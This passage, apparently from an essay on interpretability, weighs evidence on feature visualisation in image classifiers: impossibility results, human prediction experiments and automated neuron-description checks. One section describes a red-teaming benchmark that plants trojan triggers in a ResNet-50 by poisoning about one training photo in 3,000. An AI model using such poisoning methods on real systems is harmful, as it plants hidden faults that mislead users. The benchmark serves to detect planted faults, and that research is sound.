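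They measured similarity with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. They rescaled it so that 1 means as similar as two photos of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photos of two different classes. The optimised images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In the middle of the network, the activations for a crocodile photo were no closer to those for the optimised crocodile than to those for a photo of a flower or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third of the layers.

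This shows that the network processes the two kinds of image differently through most of its layers, but it is weaker evidence that the optimised image misrepresents crocodiles. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and an optimised image has unusual ones. A cartoon crocodile might also score low in those layers and still be a fair depiction of a crocodile. I expect the mismatch to matter more when the target is itself in a middle layer, where the optimised image could consist entirely of a texture that never occurs in photos.

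Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which no image in the ImageNet training set activates. Between 2% and 4% of the neurons in three ResNets were silent, as were 156 whole channels of ResNet-50. Inception-V1 had 11 silent neurons and no silent channels.

An image optimised for a silent channel looks no different from one optimised for an active channel. It can't be evidence of what the network does with photos, because photos don't activate the silent channel. More generally, an optimised image shows what a unit responds to, but not where its output goes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 modelling study in which units looked like edge detectors, but considering their outputs showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface bulged outwards or inwards.

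### Why a maximum doesn't settle the rest

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines whether a user can predict a unit's activation for a new image. It assumes she has the unit's true highest and lowest values and an image that produces each, which is more than an optimiser could normally give her. She may also know something about the kind of function the unit computes.

Suppose an image has only one pixel, and a unit's activation is lowest, at 0, when the pixel is black and highest, at 1, when it is white. In between, the activation may rise steadily, stay at 0 until the pixel is almost white, or jump to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly grey. The optimised images are the same in all three cases, so the user's best guess for a mid-grey pixel is 0.5, which she could have guessed without seeing them.

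Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. Whatever method the user has for predicting the unit's activation from the two images, there is another network of the same kind with the same two images for which her prediction is wrong by at least half of the unit's range on some input. She can't even be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

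Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little. Suppose the user knows that the unit is a weighted sum of two pixels, p and q. The sums 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q are both highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black, but if only p is white, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The optimised image shows that both pixels count, but not how much each one does. Exact prediction is guaranteed only if the activation is constant or depends linearly on a single number. If the user knows that the activation changes very slowly from one image to the next, she can at least tell which extreme a new image's activation is closer to.

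The proof shows that no method can guarantee correct predictions, because every method has some case where it fails on at least one input. This rules out inferring "this is what the unit detects" from "this is the image that activates the unit most" without other evidence. The proof doesn't establish how often predictions fail for the units of a real classifier on real photos. Nor is it a reason to prefer dataset examples, since an unrestricted function that matched any finite list of photos and activations could still take any value on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that they don't regard feature visualisation as a dead end.

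### Asking people to predict the response

Several experiments have measured how well people can use these images in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw two photos and had to choose the one that activated a certain channel of Inception-V1 more strongly. The researchers made this as easy as they could by taking one photo from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. To help them choose, participants had nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. These were either optimised images, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or photos.

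Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no help. So the optimised images carry information about natural photos, at least extreme ones. But with dataset examples, the same people were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident and gave their correct answers almost four seconds sooner.

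In the main experiment, channels picked because they looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones, and dataset examples worked better than optimised images for both. The gap was wider in a follow-up with 23 people, at 72% for optimised images and 91% for dataset examples. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better in the follow-up than those who didn't.

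The dataset examples arguably had an unfair advantage, since they were photos, like the pictures to be judged. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. But people can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit detects birds, and its top photos all show a bird on a branch, the right answer probably does too, and somebody who wrongly believes that the unit detects branches will still choose it. People can therefore succeed by recognising a familiar sort of picture, without separating the bird from the branch, which is what optimised images are mainly claimed to do.

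Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that tests this claim. They took a photo that activates a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a grey-looking square of 90 by 90 pixels over part of it. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. A person who knows that the unit responds to the bird in the photo will pick the copy in which the bird is visible.

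The researchers recruited 323 people online and kept the answers of those who passed attention checks, 50 people for each kind of help.

| Task | No help | Optimised images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photos, main experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two photos, follow-up | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| The same with a single image as help | not tested | 64% | 73% |
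| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Optimised images improved accuracy by only seven percentage points. Dataset examples, a mixture of the two, and photos with everything blurred except the most important patch helped just as much. Simple rules came close without any of these images. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible was right 63% of the time.

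In the last row, the dataset examples no longer have a large lead, which would fit the idea that they owed it to their resemblance to the right answer. This is weak evidence of even a partial success for optimisation, because all the scores are so close to the no-help score that a real difference could easily be hidden. Even the two lead authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the public. The square also has a fixed size, so it may cover both the bird and a good deal of branch. The safest conclusion is that the expected advantage of optimised images didn't appear in the task meant to reveal it.

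These results all came from one network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photos, and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Dataset examples helped people more than optimised images did in every model where the researchers tested both. They made no optimised images for vision transformers because the existing method didn't convince them. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and with dataset examples people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all of them. Scores fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder.

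A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples unexpectedly gave much higher scores with optimised images than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. This fits the suggestion that part of the noise in optimised images comes from the network. The comparison between models has a weakness, though, because people had spent years tuning the method on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term automatically for each model, but left the rest of the method unchanged.

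These results are evidence against the 2017 recipe. Later methods use different priors, and two of them, MACO and feature accentuation, have done better in similar tests. The clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected for EnergyDPS in 2026 aren't evidence either way, because the raters didn't have to predict anything.

The weakest question in the impossibility proof, whether a photo is nearer the top or the bottom of a unit's range, is very close to what Borowski and colleagues asked people. No method can guarantee the right answer, yet people found it 82% of the time. Real units evidently behave more regularly than the worst case, and people already know a lot about which pictures belong together.

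### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

Finding faults in a network is a more practical task than predicting its activations. Dataset examples may not reveal a fault, because the dataset may not contain whatever triggers it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a test of methods for finding faults by planting 12 of them, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan has a trigger that makes the network give a particular wrong label. Because the researchers know the triggers, they can tell whether somebody has found them.

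The triggers are of three types:

- Four are small patches that the researchers paste into a photo, such as a smiley that turns anything into a "bullfrog".
- Four are styles. A photo repainted in the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- Four are ordinary objects that happen to be in the picture. A fork makes the label "cicada".

The researchers planted the triggers by changing a tiny share of the training data, about one photo in 3,000 for each patch or style. The patches and styles worked between 82% and 100% of the time, and the natural objects only 31% to 43%. The natural objects are still the most realistic triggers, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to connect forks with food in much the same way.

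Casper and colleagues compared seven existing ways of making images that reveal a trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which combined two targets with two ways of representing the image. The targets were the logit of the wrong class and a set of ten neurons from the layer before the logits. To choose the neurons, they doubled each neuron's activation in turn and kept the ten that raised the wrong class's logit most.

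The best method on average, which wasn't one of these four, uses an image generator to design a patch, pastes the patch into many different photos, and adjusts it until the network mislabels them. It may have done best because its objective better fits the question of what besides a cicada raises the "cicada" score. The "cicada" logit is the right target for that question, but an image optimised only to raise it can show cicadas, which the network also learned to recognise, without revealing the fork. Some triggers are even harder to find because they work only in one kind of photo. A strawberry produces the label "goose" only on a picture of a red wolf, so an image optimised from noise would have to contain both.

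Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even with photos that contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues judged that the methods for making images achieved more without such photos, though these methods also left much room for improvement. The benchmark is an imperfect stand-in for real faults, because networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. A method that misses trojans may therefore do worse on faults that nobody planted.

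### Treating the image as a hypothesis

A natural reply is that an optimised image only suggests what a unit responds to, such as curly fur, and that researchers should then check the suggestion by other means. Cammarata and colleagues did this with curve detectors, using optimised images only as a starting point.

I think the reply is right, but it means an optimised image has to suggest true things that dataset examples would have missed, rather than beat them at helping people predict activations on ordinary photos. None of the experiments that ask people to predict activations measures whether an image suggests such things. The experiments with planted faults come closest, because the user has to come up with the trigger herself.

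Casper and colleagues also explain why the checking is necessary. Even when a person can interpret an optimised picture, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern in it rather than to what the person sees. To address this, their method, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that have the same effect as the optimised picture when pasted into a photo. If a real photo of a fork also produces the label "cicada", a hidden pattern in the optimised fork is unlikely to be the explanation.

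Several checks for individual neurons now run automatically. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, start from dataset examples, but their last step would work for a description from any source, including an optimised image:

1. Keep only neurons with a clear preference, which means that their top 1% of activations are at least ten times the median.
2. Take a neuron's top 20 photos, crop each to the area where the neuron is most active, and group similar crops.
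3. Use CLIP to choose the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group.
4. Have a text-to-image model draw new pictures of each phrase, and feed them to the network.

The activation rate is the share of these new pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photos do. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the top photos suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the beards probably appeared in the top photos by coincidence.

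On a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for an earlier method called CLIP-Dissect. This gap overstates how much better the descriptions are, because their procedure discards every description that scores below the initial average and then averages the rest. For example, four descriptions with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 have an average of 0.55. Discarding the two low ones raises the average to 0.85 without improving any description. Without this verification step, their method scores 73%, which is the better figure to compare with 58%, though it still excludes the neurons that the first step rejected.

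Discarding bad descriptions is still useful, but it doesn't explain more neurons. The bigger limitation is that the test only checks whether images generated from a description activate the neuron, not whether other images do too. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of curly coats will activate it nearly every time, because the text-to-image model draws the coats on dogs. The description passes although it is much too narrow. To catch this, a researcher would also have to test near misses, such as smooth-haired dogs and curly wigs.

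*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures both to search for a description of a neuron and to test it. A language model proposes a phrase, a text-to-image model draws five pictures of it, and the language model uses the neuron's average activation on those pictures to propose a new phrase. After ten rounds, the method selects the phrase with the highest score. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the selected phrases weren't in the list of class names the search started from.

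They then tested the phrases in two ways besides drawing more pictures. The first was to remove the named object from a photo. For a neuron labelled "steam train", an image-editing model took out the train and left the rest of the scene, and the neuron's activation fell almost to zero. The same happened with a volcano. This is the kind of test needed for the bird on the branch, and it is much more precise than using a grey square. But the editing model sometimes leaves part of the object behind or damages the picture, so a failed test could be due to either the label or the edit.

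The other test covers a neuron's whole range. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to measure how well each image in a dataset matched the phrase, then correlated the results with the neuron's activation. They had good reason to want such a test. Their scores on an existing benchmark were excellent, but that benchmark also relies on generated pictures, its measures fail some published sanity checks, and the scores dropped when the search used a different image generator from the benchmark's.

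LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods compared, but it was only about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation was unlikely because most images in a dataset contain nothing related to "steam train", and their match with the phrase varies for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Still, a phrase can pass both the picture test and the removal test and explain very little of how a neuron's activation varies between photos.

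A search through phrases can also start in the wrong place. LINE did poorly on one feature related to graduation gowns, apparently because none of the class names it started from led to it. DiffExplainer, which follows the gradient without having to put the target into words, often reached higher activations, though with more visual noise. For a target that nobody has thought to name, an optimised image may be the better source of a first guess, which can then be tested like any other.
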